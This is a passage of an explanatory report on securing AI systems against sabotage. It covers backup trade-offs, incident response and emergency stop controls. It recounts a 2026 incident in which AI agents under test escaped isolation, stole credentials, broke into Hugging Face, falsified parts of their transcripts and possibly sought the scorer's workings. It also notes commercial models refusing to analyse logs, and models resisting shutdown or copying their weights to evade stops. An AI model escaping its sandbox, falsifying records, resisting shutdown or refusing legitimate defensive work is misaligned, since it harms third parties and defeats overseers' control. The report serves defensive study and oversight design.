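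These delays and approvals should apply to deletion, not to stopping the model. Stopping it leaves the files intact, so the approval rules for the emergency power switch can prioritise speed more.

### More copies, more chances of theft

Every extra copy makes total loss less likely but gives a thief another target. Suppose that in a given year each copy has a 5 per cent chance of being destroyed and a 1 per cent chance of being stolen, and that all these events are independent.

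| Copies | Chance of losing every copy | Chance that someone steals at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 2 | 0.25 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 3 | 0.01 per cent | 3 per cent |

The second copy removes most of the risk of loss. The third removes little more, yet adds about as much risk of theft as the second did. If *d* is the chance of destruction, *t* the chance of theft, *L* the harm from losing the model and *S* the harm from its theft, then an operator with *n* copies benefits from one more when

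*dⁿ*(1 − *d*)*L* > *t*(1 − *t*)*ⁿS*.

With the numbers in the table, a second copy is worthwhile if theft would do less than about 4.8 times as much harm as loss, and a third only if theft would do less than about a quarter as much harm as loss. The ambulance operator would probably want three copies, because losing the model could endanger patients, while a thief would gain little from it. A company whose model could help someone build weapons might not want even a second unprotected copy.

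The percentages are invented, and the benefit disappears if one account can delete every copy.

Encryption improves the trade-off. If it cut the chance of a useful theft from the second copy to 0.1 per cent, that copy would be worthwhile until theft was about 48 times as harmful as loss. But losing the key would then mean losing the copy. To reduce that risk, the operator can split the key into five parts, any three of which can rebuild it, and give each part to a different person. A thief would need three parts, while the operator could lose two and still rebuild the key. If each part had a 5 per cent chance of loss, the chance of losing at least three would be about 0.1 per cent. Three people cannot always meet within the ambulance service's thirty-minute limit, so this arrangement suits the offline copy but not the one that West uses to answer calls.

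Immutable copies have another drawback. An operator may decide to destroy a dangerous model, or a court may order it to delete personal data, but the backup can't be deleted until its retention period ends. Destroying the encryption key makes the copy unreadable at once, but an attacker could use the same command. The operator therefore has to decide whether it would be worse to lose the copy to an attacker or to be slow to destroy it, and set the delay on deleting keys accordingly. For the ambulance model, a month is reasonable. For a model too dangerous to let anyone steal, a delay of a few hours and a requirement for three approvers may be better.

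## The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, and how to respond to a suspected attack

Delayed deletion and separate backups give an operator more time to stop an attack, but staff still have to notice it and agree on what to do. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The agents were looking for information about their test and did not try to disable the service, so this was not sabotage. But intruders with that much access could probably have deleted data too. Defenders can learn from the speed and scale of the break-in, and from how long it took to identify the source.

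The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit software flaws. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another. About 700 of them took part in the attack. They got out of the test environment and into Hugging Face's systems by exploiting software flaws and using login credentials that people had left exposed online. There they found more credentials, which they used to get further access.

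### What each company noticed

OpenAI's *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes two earlier alerts. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected a machine probing others on the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using a shared software server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The activity had an innocent explanation, since a hacking test is supposed to produce hacking.

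The agents overloaded the same server on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised administrator account. They took the server offline, saved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server went into service early on 6 July, and the tests resumed on 7 July. Less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents had reached the internet again by another route. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warnings and failed to act on others.

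| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 July, 04:38 | A Hugging Face server first gives the agents confidential data |
| 11 July, 16:07 | The agents first run a command on a Hugging Face server |
| 13 July, 14:14 | Last recorded action, after Hugging Face cut off network access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether its own data are affected |
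| 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI receives an alert about its own systems |
| 19 July, 17:37 | OpenAI starts to stop the tests |
| 20 July | The two companies connect their investigations |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

The agents were inside Hugging Face's systems for about 58 hours, mostly over a weekend. They went from running code on one server to administrator control of several groups of machines in less than 13 hours, so a team that waited until Monday morning to look at Saturday's alerts would have been far too late. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions, according to a summary quoted by the security writer Bruce Schneier (Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). On 11 July alone there were 7,677, or about one every 11 seconds.

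Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts security alerts with revealing the attack. According to the company's later timeline, as summarised in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) by the IT company noze, several security tools had produced warnings, but nobody gave them a high enough priority or connected them while the attack was under way. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

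### How OpenAI found that it was the source

When Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, it knew that AI agents were responsible but not which model they used or who ran them. OpenAI's alert of 19 July concerned its own network, and at first nothing connected it to Hugging Face. The next day, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an outside account, and contacted Hugging Face to have the credentials cancelled.

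Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its attacker had taken them. Its records also contained the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. OpenAI learned from this request that it was responsible, as the programmer Simon Willison points out in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026). The evidence is strong because the two organisations collected it separately. If either had deleted its records while cleaning up, they might have taken much longer to make the connection.

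Outsiders have checked less of what happened inside OpenAI. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine only the period from 7 to 13 July. METR says its agreed period began on 26 June, though it concentrated on the days from 7 July and did not assess how OpenAI investigated or responded. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings, but the account of the missed alerts still comes mostly from OpenAI.

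The agents' motive is also disputed, even though investigators could read their reasoning. Hugging Face believes they wanted to steal the test's solutions. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because many of them had tasks that were impossible to complete honestly. A victim who sees only the commands an attacker ran has much less evidence of motive.

Schneier says that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have caused an international crisis. Between 16 and 20 July, the public knew that an AI system had attacked Hugging Face but not who owned it, and a government could easily have blamed a rival. Schneier also asks why the authorities have not charged OpenAI under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. That law generally requires knowing or intentional access, and nobody has reported that an OpenAI employee ordered the attack. Tracing an attack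 to the machines it came from may therefore not show who, if anyone, intended it.

### Responding in the right order

Incident response is the work of confirming, containing, investigating and recovering from an attack. NIST's 2012 guide, SP 800-61, divided it into four phases, ending with a review. Revision 3, published in April 2025, instead uses the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, including who is responsible and what the organisation owns. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident itself. Staff should apply lessons as soon as they learn them, because recovery can take months and another attack may come before it ends. At OpenAI, responders saw the message board on 27 June, but the leaders in charge of incident response still did not understand its significance when the tests resumed on 7 July.

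The guide leaves detailed procedures to each organisation. An AI operator should first confirm the alarm through a second source that the intruder could not falsify. On 19 July agents obtained credentials belonging to OpenAI's own monitoring tool, so a second reading from that tool would have been weak confirmation. Checking an electricity meter, sending a guard to look or telephoning the owner of a suspicious account would be better.

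One named person, with a deputy, should then take charge. The operator should have a written list of what this person may order without asking anyone. OpenAI now plans to specify who may pause work, isolate systems, notify others and approve a restart.

The operator should protect people before machines. Staff should leave a room that an intruder may have entered, and nobody should investigate an open door alone. The operator should also warn the people who depend on the service, so that an ambulance dispatcher, for example, can prepare to rank calls by hand.

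Responders need to talk where the attacker cannot listen. By the evening of 11 July, the agents had a working credential for Hugging Face's staff messaging system. There is no published report that they read the responders' messages, but an intruder who did so could have learned which accounts the company was about to close. Staff can avoid this problem by using phones and accounts outside the company's systems, as long as they have each other's numbers on paper.

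Isolating a machine usually means cutting its network connections while leaving it switched on, because its memory may contain evidence or the only surviving copy of a model's weights. The operator also needs an up-to-date list of what is running. OpenAI reported that it had shut down every job using the experimental model's family by 23 July, then found another version still running on 29 July.

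Investigators should copy logs to a place the intruder cannot reach before anyone cleans up. METR found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, making it look as if they had run a different command. All the falsification it saw was on a small scale, and OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use. Even so, investigators should check an AI agent's own record against server and network logs.

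Hugging Face used AI to analyse the logs in hours instead of days. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the logs because they contained real attack commands, so it ran an open-weight model on its own machines. Hugging Face advises other defenders to have such a model ready. Running the model in-house also keeps stolen passwords that appear in the logs from leaving the company.

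The next step is to replace every password and key that the intruder could have read, including those with no sign of misuse. According to noze, a simple search of Hugging Face's logs found only a quarter of the secrets that investigators recovered by decoding the agents' traffic. The operator has to shut the intruder out before issuing replacements, or the intruder may steal those too.

Responders can then restore services from copies known to be clean, in the order that users and other systems need them. To choose a clean copy, they need to know when the intrusion began, and investigators often find that it began earlier than they first thought. OpenAI's first recorded alert was on 27 June, but it later found that agents had been writing files to the shared server since 20 April. A backup made in mid-June, before the alert, would therefore have looked safer than it was.

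Responders should also expect the intruder to return. On 19 July, agents based on a different model found a secret key that earlier agents had left in storage, and used it to regain administrator control of OpenAI's software server. An operator can set an alarm on each cancelled account and key, because any attempt to use one would show that somebody still has it.

### Two hours at the East site

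At 2 a.m. a door alarm sounds at the hypothetical ambulance operator's East site, and 40 training jobs fail within three minutes. The two events may be unrelated. Suppose the site has 150 false door alarms and 50 waves of failed jobs a year, at random times. The expected number of times that one falls within ten minutes of the other is

150 × 50 × 20 / 525,600 = 0.29 per year,

where 20 is the length of the window in minutes and 525,600 is the number of minutes in a year. An innocent coincidence should therefore happen about once every three and a half years. That is rare enough to justify waking someone, but it does not prove an attack.

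| Time | What the team learns | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Door alarm; jobs begin to fail | The guard checks the camera; the engineer on duty phones the incident lead |
| 02:02 | The outer door is open and nobody is in view | The guard calls the police; staff leave the server hall |
| 02:05 | The ambulance service is still getting normal answers | The lead starts a call on separate phones, moves all requests to West, and pauses deletions and account changes at both sites |
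| 02:09 | Police find a contractor who had propped the door open | The guard confirms his identity with his employer |
| 02:20 | The power supply was normal; a separate log shows that one administrator's account cancelled all 40 jobs | The lead phones the administrator at home |
| 02:25 | She was asleep and did not cancel them | The lead blocks the account and disconnects the control plane from both sites, leaving the machines on |
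| 02:50 | The same account tried to delete checkpoints at 02:07, but the pause prevented it | Engineers copy the logs and start replacing credentials |
| 03:30 | The weights at West match their signed checksum | West keeps serving |
| 04:00 | Nobody has tried the blocked account again | Engineers start rebuilding the control plane from trusted software |

The door alarm and the failed jobs were unrelated, so the team needed to explain each one separately. If the lead had assumed one cause for both, finding the contractor at 02:09 might have ended the investigation just as the intruder was trying to delete the checkpoints.

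West can easily handle the overnight requests but not the load at the busiest hour, so the lead has to decide before that hour whether East can safely serve requests again.

### Acting too early and acting too late

At 02:05 the lead did not know whether there was an attack, but two of her possible actions would do little harm if there was none. Let *C* be the harm an action does if the alarm is false, and *B* the net harm it prevents if the attack is real. If *p* is the chance of an attack, the action is worthwhile when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or

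*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

| Action at 02:05 | *C* | *B* | Worthwhile if the chance of an attack is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause deletions | 1 | 99 | 1 per cent |
| Move requests to West | 5 | 95 | 5 per cent |
| Stop the model at both sites | 300 | 100 | 75 per cent |

The numbers are invented, but stopping both sites would clearly do much more harm than the other two actions. The team needed 20 minutes to confirm the attack and would then have needed at least 25 to restart the model. Dispatchers can manage without the model for only 30 minutes, and they would have been without it for at least 45. If the lead thought the chance of an attack was 20 per cent, she was right to take the first two actions and not the third. By 02:25 she was almost certain of an attack, but disconnecting the control plane had removed most of the reason to stop the model.

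The same reasoning supports removing a suspected insider's access in stages. Staged removal has a drawback against a patient intruder with several accounts, because blocking the one account defenders know about prompts the intruder to switch to another. If the intruder can't destroy anything quickly, responders may do better to find all the accounts first and close them together.

On 19 July, OpenAI's responders began stopping the tests five and a half hours after the alert. During that delay, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets and gained full control of a machine on OpenAI's network. If OpenAI had stopped the run on 27 June, it would have lost some test results, whereas by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible. Stopping the June run might not have prevented the break-in, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from later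 runs, but it would have given staff a reason to investigate the message board before starting those runs.

### Provoking an operator into stopping its own system

A saboteur who cannot stop a system directly could try to frighten its operator into shutting it down. In May 2021 the American fuel company Colonial Pipeline shut down its own pipeline for about five days after ransomware infected its business computers. The criminals wanted a ransom and are not known to have reached the pipeline's controls, but the company feared that the infection would spread.

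Suppose the ambulance operator had a rule to stop both sites whenever a door alarm and a wave of failed jobs occurred together. An attacker who could cause both once a week, with a 45-minute outage each time, would keep the service down for 39 hours a year without gaining access to the model. A false claim to have planted a backdoor, the method Delaney mentions, could stop the service for days.

Automatic shutdowns carry the same risk. OpenAI is developing a system that ends a test if staff do not answer an alert within a short time. This suits a test of hacking skills, because nobody outside the company depends on it and continuing could be dangerous. If the ambulance model had a similar rule, an attacker could stop the service by triggering an alert and flooding the engineers' phones with calls.

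Before stopping an important service, operators can require at least one piece of evidence that an outsider could not easily create, which makes it harder to provoke a shutdown. An unexplained change to the weights might qualify, but a door alarm would not, because an outsider could easily set it off. Operators can also make a precautionary stop expire after a set time unless the person in charge renews it, and keep secret exactly what triggers a stop. After a false alarm, someone should investigate who caused it, because an attacker may be testing how the operator reacts.

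These rules can make a team so quick to suspect provocation that it dismisses a real attack, and an attacker could encourage this by causing false alarms for weeks beforehand. Reversible steps such as pausing deletions help because the operator can take them at every alarm without causing the outage an attacker may want.

### Whom to tell, and how soon

Responders also have to notify authorities while they still have little information. The European Union's NIS2 directive covers many medium-sized and large organisations, including cloud and data-centre providers. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within a month of that notice. If the ambulance operator were in the EU and confirmed the attack at 02:25 on a Tuesday, its early warning would be due by 02:25 on Wednesday and its fuller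 notice by 02:25 on Friday.

British and American duties depend more on what kind of organisation is affected.

| Rule | Who has to report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| UK Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services; larger cloud providers | 72 hours |
| UK General Data Protection Regulation | Organisations whose data breach may put people at risk | 72 hours |
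| US Securities and Exchange Commission rule | Companies listed on the stock market | Four business days after deciding that the incident is material, meaning important to investors |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced AI models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The UK government introduced a bill in November 2025 that would add a requirement to give first notice within 24 hours and extend the rules to data centres. In the United States, a 2022 law requires CISA to make critical-infrastructure companies report serious incidents within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24, but the duty begins only when CISA's final rule takes effect. California's law mostly concerns deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, so it might not cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

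A company whose own agents break into someone else's system also needs to warn the victim, who may be able to change passwords or save evidence before it is lost. OpenAI told Hugging Face on the day it found the connection. But it learned in August of the access to the portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and did not tell the Australian government until 10 September. Even if it learned on the last day of August, the delay was about ten days, whereas a 24-hour rule would have required a first notice by 1 September. A company may need weeks to work out exactly what its agents did, but it can warn the victim early and say that the investigation is unfinished.

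## The emergency power switch, and who may stop the system

An operator under attack may have to stop its own system, so it needs a way to do so even if an intruder controls the software. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off switch, a large red button that cuts the electricity to everything in the room. American engineers designed it for fires. Making such a switch easy to use in an emergency also makes it easier to misuse, and the same is true of the software commands that stop a model.

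### Why computer rooms have a red button

In 1959 a fire in an Air Force computer room at the Pentagon burned for more than five hours, fed by magnetic tape. TechTarget's *Data center EPO vulnerability fixed in 2011 National Electrical Code* (2010) traces the emergency power switch to this fire. Congress then asked the National Fire Protection Association, which writes American fire and electrical codes, for rules to protect computer rooms.

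The emergency power switch is mainly there to keep firefighters from being electrocuted. In an ordinary building they can switch off the main breaker, but in a data centre this may only start the generators or move the servers onto batteries, as Consulting-Specifying Engineer's *EPO or No* explains. A fire crew has no time to study the wiring diagrams.

Article 645 of the National Electrical Code calls for a switch that disconnects all the electronic equipment in a computer room or in a marked zone of it. A similar control must cut off the room's own cooling and close the dampers that keep smoke out of the air ducts. In return, according to EC&M's *Emergency Power Off Systems Explained*, the article allows less strict wiring rules under the raised floor. An operator that follows the ordinary wiring rules does not need the switch.

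If all 1,000 accelerators at the hypothetical ambulance operator's East site were in one zone, one press of the switch would stop them all. If the room were divided into four zones, a mistaken press would stop only 250, but a training run that used the whole room would still stop. A sudden loss of power erases what is in memory but not what is on disk. East would lose the training done since its last checkpoint, at most six hours, but no saved weights.

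Fire panels can cut the power before the sprinklers open, without anyone pressing the switch, according to TechTarget's *What is an emergency power off (EPO) button?*. The fire standard NFPA 75 also calls for disconnection when an extinguishing gas floods the room, unless a risk assessment shows that the equipment needs continuous power. An operator should find out which of its fire alarms can cut the room's power, since a faulty detector could do the same damage as a careless visitor who presses the switch.

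Since 2011 the code has let operators put the switch in a locked room that firefighters can enter, if the local authority agrees. It also lets a site that must run continuously, for public safety or other reasons, omit the usual buttons if it meets five conditions. These include fire detection, a suppression system and a qualified person always available to show firefighters how to cut the power. The ambulance operator could probably qualify, but it would have to keep such a person on duty every night. An engineer who worked on the change told TechTarget that firefighters saw the loss of the button as a big step backwards for safety.

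### Within reach, but protected

US federal agencies choose their safeguards from NIST's catalogue, *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*. Its emergency shutoff control, PE-10, which the website Open Security Architecture reproduces, requires an organisation to be able to shut off power in an emergency, to put the switches where authorised staff can reach them, and to protect them "from unauthorized activation". Cloudaware's *PE-10 Emergency Shutoff (M)(H)* gives the version for cloud services used by the US government, which requires labelled, covered switches near more than one exit.

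A cover over the switch prevents some accidents, but operators have found others hard to prevent. On Easter Sunday 2003, emergency switches cut the power to a new data centre belonging to Trinity Information Services, an American healthcare company. The fire marshal then let the company bypass the switches. But a mistake in the building plans had hidden a loop around the bypass, and the switches cut the power again in 2008.

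A cover also does not stop someone who means to press the button. On 15 April 2007 a contract technician went into a data centre belonging to the organisation that runs most of California's power grid, broke the glass over the switch and pushed it. UPI's *Man attempted to shut down power grid* (2007) reports that he was upset with his employer and that the grid operator could not communicate with the electricity market for about two hours. There was no blackout, mainly because little electricity was in use on a Sunday night. Twenty technicians needed seven hours to restore the computers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Alleged saboteur of power grid gained access despite warning*.

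The switch was already behind card readers and a handprint scanner, so moving it to a locked room would not have stopped him. His employer had warned the grid operator days earlier to keep him out, but staff had withdrawn only some of his access. That evening he tried and failed to log in to the computer network, but a couple of hours later he got through the doors. Miller (2007), in *Guilty Plea in EPO Incident at Power Facility*, reports that camera footage and his access code identified him, which helped prosecutors but did not prevent the sabotage. Like the Beijing engineer's old password, his pass should have stopped working on the day he lost permission to use it.

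### The power cut at British Airways

A technician can stop a data centre without touching the emergency switch. On 27 May 2017 British Airways cancelled 479 flights, 59 per cent of its timetable, and another 193 the next day. Willie Walsh, chief executive of the airline's owner, IAG, said that an engineer had disconnected a power supply at a data centre near Heathrow, and that a surge caused major damage when the power came back. Walsh said the engineer had permission to be on site but not "to do what he did" (Weiss and Katz, 2017, *British Airways*).

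The failure severely disrupted the journeys of about 75,000 passengers. IAG first estimated the cost at about £80 million, including lost revenue (Tadeo and Jasper, *British Airways Owner Says Data Center Outage Cost £80M*, 2017). By July the figure was £58 million, or roughly £770 per passenger (BBC, *British Airways owner IAG says IT chaos cost £58m*, 2017). The later figure may not be a correction, since BTW Media's analysis treats the amount in the company's accounts as compensation and baggage claims, without lost revenue.

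BTW Media found no published independent report, so the company is the only source for the story of the engineer. IAG had some reason to prefer that story, because one person's mistake is less embarrassing than a backup system that didn't work. If Walsh's account is right, turning the power back on did more lasting damage than turning it off. A stop procedure should therefore include the restart, in which staff first check that the power is stable, then start the network and storage, and then start the programs that depend on them.

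### Stopping the model without cutting the power

Operators can stop an AI system in smaller steps than a power switch allows. The table uses the example of the ambulance operator, whose West site would keep answering requests if East lost power.

| Action | What stops | What survives | Time to undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the agents' tools and accounts | Their actions in other systems | Rankings for dispatchers | Minutes |
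| Pause training | Work on the next version | The service and the last checkpoint | Minutes |
| Block requests at both sites | All rankings | Weights in memory, logs | Seconds |
| Shut down the serving programs at both sites | All rankings | Stored weights, machines | At least 25 minutes |
| Cut the power at East | Everything in the room | West, files on disk | Hours |

The power switch is a poor way to stop a model that runs in several places. To stop this one, someone would have to cut the power at both sites. Blocking requests is faster and easier to reverse, and it preserves the evidence in memory.

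But the first four actions normally pass through the control plane, and an intruder there could make a command appear to succeed when it hasn't. The operator should check from outside the control plane that the command worked, for example by sending the model a test request, and should have network staff who can disconnect a site by hand. The power switch remains useful if everything else fails.

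### What the law requires

The EU AI Act's rule on human oversight (European Commission, *Article 14*) requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to let the people assigned to oversee it halt the system "in a safe state" with a "stop" button or a similar procedure. The act counts systems that rank emergency calls as high-risk, so an ambulance operator in the EU would have to comply. The duty will apply to such systems from December 2027, after a postponement.

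The article does not define a safe state. For the ambulance model, it should at least mean that dispatchers see a clear notice telling them to rank calls by hand. If the last ranking stayed on the screen, they might keep following it while new patients waited.

Article 14 also requires two competent people to separately confirm a match from certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. The article does not specify how many people are needed to use the stop button.

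In 2024, California came close to requiring developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down promptly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defined a "full shutdown" as ending a model's training and the operation of every copy or modified version that the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and write down in advance the conditions for ordering one. The definition left out copies that other people had downloaded, which a developer cannot stop.

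Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. California's 2025 law, SB 53, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down. In September 2026 Newsom ordered state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory "kill switch" was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). The order does not itself require one.

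### How many people should have to agree?

Suppose the ambulance operator gives five people the power to stop the model at both sites. Each has a 1 per cent chance of misusing it in a given year, whether from malice or because someone has tricked them. In an emergency, each has a 90 per cent chance of being reachable. If *n* people hold keys and the rule requires *k* of them, the chance that at least *k* are available is

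Σ C(*n*, *i*) *pⁱ*(1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *k* to *n*,

where *p* is 0.9 and C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* people from *n*. With *p* = 0.01, the same formula gives the chance that enough of them misuse their keys.

| Approvals needed | Chance of misuse in a year | Chance of being able to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 per cent | 99.999 per cent |
| 2 | 0.1 per cent | 99.95 per cent |
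| 3 | 0.001 per cent | 99.1 per cent |
| 5 | Almost none | 59 per cent |

Requiring a second approval prevents nearly all the misuse and has very little downside. If the operator faces one real emergency a year, requiring two people is better than requiring one unless a failed stop would do more than about 107 times as much harm as a wrongful one. A third approval is worthwhile only if a wrongful stop would do more than about eight times as much harm as a failed one.

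These estimates assume that the keyholders fail independently, but they may not. One convincing email could deceive several of them, or a manager might put pressure on two subordinates at once. If such events had a 0.5 per cent chance per year of producing two bad approvals, the risk in the second row would rise from 0.1 to about 0.6 per cent. But the table overstates the danger from unconnected keyholders, because two people who misuse their keys months apart are not acting together.

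Keyholders can also be unreachable for the same reason, such as being asleep. At 3 a.m. each of the five might have only a 60 per cent chance of answering the phone. Two approvals would then be possible 91 per cent of the time, and three only 68 per cent. A rota that always keeps two keyholders on duty would help more than adding a sixth who sleeps at the same hours as the others.

The table also leaves out time. NIST warns organisations to consider the risk of dual authorisation when protecting public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. If staff call two approvers one after the other, and each takes four minutes to answer and understand the problem, the system stops eight minutes late. AI agents acting at the rate of the busiest day of the Hugging Face break-in would take about 44 more actions in that time.

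The operator can set different rules for different actions. A single engineer should be able to pause training or withdraw an agent's accounts, since a mistake there does little harm. One keyholder could also block requests to the ambulance model for ten minutes while a second decides whether to extend the stop. If the second does not answer, the service resumes, well within the half hour that dispatchers can manage without it. If a model might be attacking other companies, it is safer to keep it stopped until two people approve a restart. Deleting the weights should still need two approvals before it begins. Whatever the rules for software, the red button must work with one press in a fire.

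### Who decides whether a stop is legitimate

Staff can't work out during an emergency whether someone with a correct key was entitled to use it. The operator's rules should therefore specify who may order each kind of stop, on what grounds, and who can overrule the order. The vetoed California bill would have made senior staff responsible for ensuring that the developer followed its own written conditions.

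An order from outside is harder to judge. If someone claiming to represent a ministry tells the ambulance operator to stop its model, staff should call the ministry back on a number they already have and ask for the legal basis. If the order is genuine and lawful, they must obey it even if they disagree, though they can challenge it in court. They should also ask for time to warn the dispatchers, since even a lawful order can endanger patients if it takes effect unannounced.

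Engineers who hold no key may be the first to notice something dangerous. If they have no lawful way to act, some may commit the well-meant sabotage that the operator's rules forbid. They need a keyholder they can reach at any hour, protection from punishment for a false alarm raised in good faith, and someone outside their own team to appeal to if the keyholder ignores them. The decision to restart should not belong only to a manager whose project loses money while the system is down.

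### Why the AI system should not judge its own stop

An AI system could compare a stop order with thousands of earlier commands in seconds, at any hour. It might notice, for example, that a keyholder's account was suddenly active in another country. Staff should welcome such warnings but should not give the system a veto, because one reason to have a stop is that the system's own judgement may have gone wrong. A model with a hidden fault could mistake every attempt to correct it for an attack.

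An intruder could also exploit the veto by tampering with the weights to make the model reject the operator's order and accept a forged one. Even an undamaged model would have to rely on messages and records that other people can falsify.

People also make mistakes about when to stop a system, and they can be corrupt. But their faults have different sources from the model's, and other people can overrule them. Investigators can question them afterwards, and an employer or a court can hold them responsible. Nobody can question a model or hold it responsible in a comparable way, and the operator may have retrained or replaced it by the time an inquiry begins. In some experiments, AI models have interfered with attempts to shut them down. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) treats a misaligned or compromised model as a form of insider threat, and a sensible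 employer would not ask a suspected insider to approve the removal of their own access.

The same reasoning applies to defence. If a model believed it was under attack, it might copy its weights to another company's servers or lock out the administrators it suspected. To an outsider, this would look the same as a model escaping from its operator, and it could leave the people entitled to stop the system unable to do so. The operator already has backups, so the extra copy would add little protection. Automatic defences are still useful if people set their limits in advance and can switch them off, as with the pause on mass deletions. They should run under accounts that the model and its agents cannot use.

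### If the operator is captured or coerced

A serious objection to giving people the last word is that a criminal can threaten one of them, and a hostile group could take over the whole company. A system that refused illegitimate orders might then protect the public from its own operator.

Ordinary safeguards can help if an attacker threatens one keyholder. Requiring a second approver in another building makes the threat less useful. The keyholder could also have a duress code, like those used by banks and alarm companies, which appears to work normally but silently calls for help. If the attacker still succeeds, the system goes down, but the remaining keyholders can restore it.

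A captured company is much harder to deal with, but giving the AI a veto would help little. Captors who hold the building can press the red button or cut the power cable. If they want to keep using the model, they can try to retrain it until it obeys. The veto would also leave every honest operator with a system that might refuse to stop, and no reliable way to predict when it would.

The objection is more convincing when applied to orders to act than to orders to stop. A model could reasonably refuse to help captors spy on their opponents, just as an employee could, and still let people switch it off. Captors may also refuse to stop a system that is doing harm, which is a reason to give courts or regulators outside the company the power to order a stop.

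A captured operator could still stop a service when doing so would cause the most harm. The ambulance service can reduce the harm by arranging for another supplier to take over and by practising ranking calls by hand. Those precautions would work equally well after a fire, a mistake or a wrongful order.

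## The draft Security Level 5 standard for AI data centres

The ambulance operator could afford most of the precautions described so far. A developer whose model is a target for the world's best intelligence services needs much more, including special buildings, chips and staff that take years to arrange. In March 2026 the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that works with AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists, published a draft standard for such developers. The draft protects better against theft than against sabotage, partly because of where its security levels come from.

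### A scale designed for theft

*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) sorts attackers who might try to steal a model's weights into five classes of increasing ability. Each Security Level is the protection needed to stop the class with the same number.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Opportunistic professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
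| 3 | Criminal gangs and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations of leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations of the most capable agencies | 1,000 experts, several years, up to $1 billion |

The researchers interviewed 32 experts and estimated how well each class of attacker could carry out each method of attack. Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, counts 38 methods in its summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The estimates are rounded averages of expert opinion, and RAND treats the classes as points on a continuous scale.

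The number of people working for an attacker may already be a poor measure of its capability. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the study's lead author, expects AI to strengthen attackers who have few resources. About 1,200 AI agents were active in the OpenAI test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, although they lacked a spy agency's informants and long preparation.

RAND left integrity and availability out of the study, so a company that reaches Level 3 on this scale may still be unable to recover from a fire or a mass deletion. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the scheme to research ideas, which are harder to protect because an employee can give one away in a short conversation. Its levels also concern disclosure. Banerjee and Aarne found no equivalent scale for integrity.

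### The attacker the draft assumes

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attacker like the one in the table's last row, who has expertise years ahead of public knowledge and access that a state has built up over decades. They have in mind an AI company that is close to automating its own research and that rival states would want to steal from or stop. Each company decides which of its models are dangerous enough to need this protection.

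The standard is meant to let companies reach Level 5 by 2028 or 2029, within six months of deciding to do so. Six months is too short to construct a building or design a chip, so the first draft covers only requirements with long lead times. It adds guidance to 43 controls, nearly all from NIST's catalogue of safeguards. A web edition updated in June 2026 also has 43 controls and is still version 0.1, but changes the approach to vetting.

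### One engineer and one piece of code

Under the draft, an engineer who wants to change how a protected model trains works in a Red Zone, a sealed area with no gaps in its walls, floor or ceiling and normally no windows. Shielding stops the equipment's radio signals from escaping, because a spy outside could pick them up and decode them. The draft bans wireless devices, cameras and microphones, so she leaves her phone behind.

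She enters through a vestibule, where she must prove her identity in more than one way and sensors check that nobody has slipped in with her. Inside, at least two authorised people must be present at all times.

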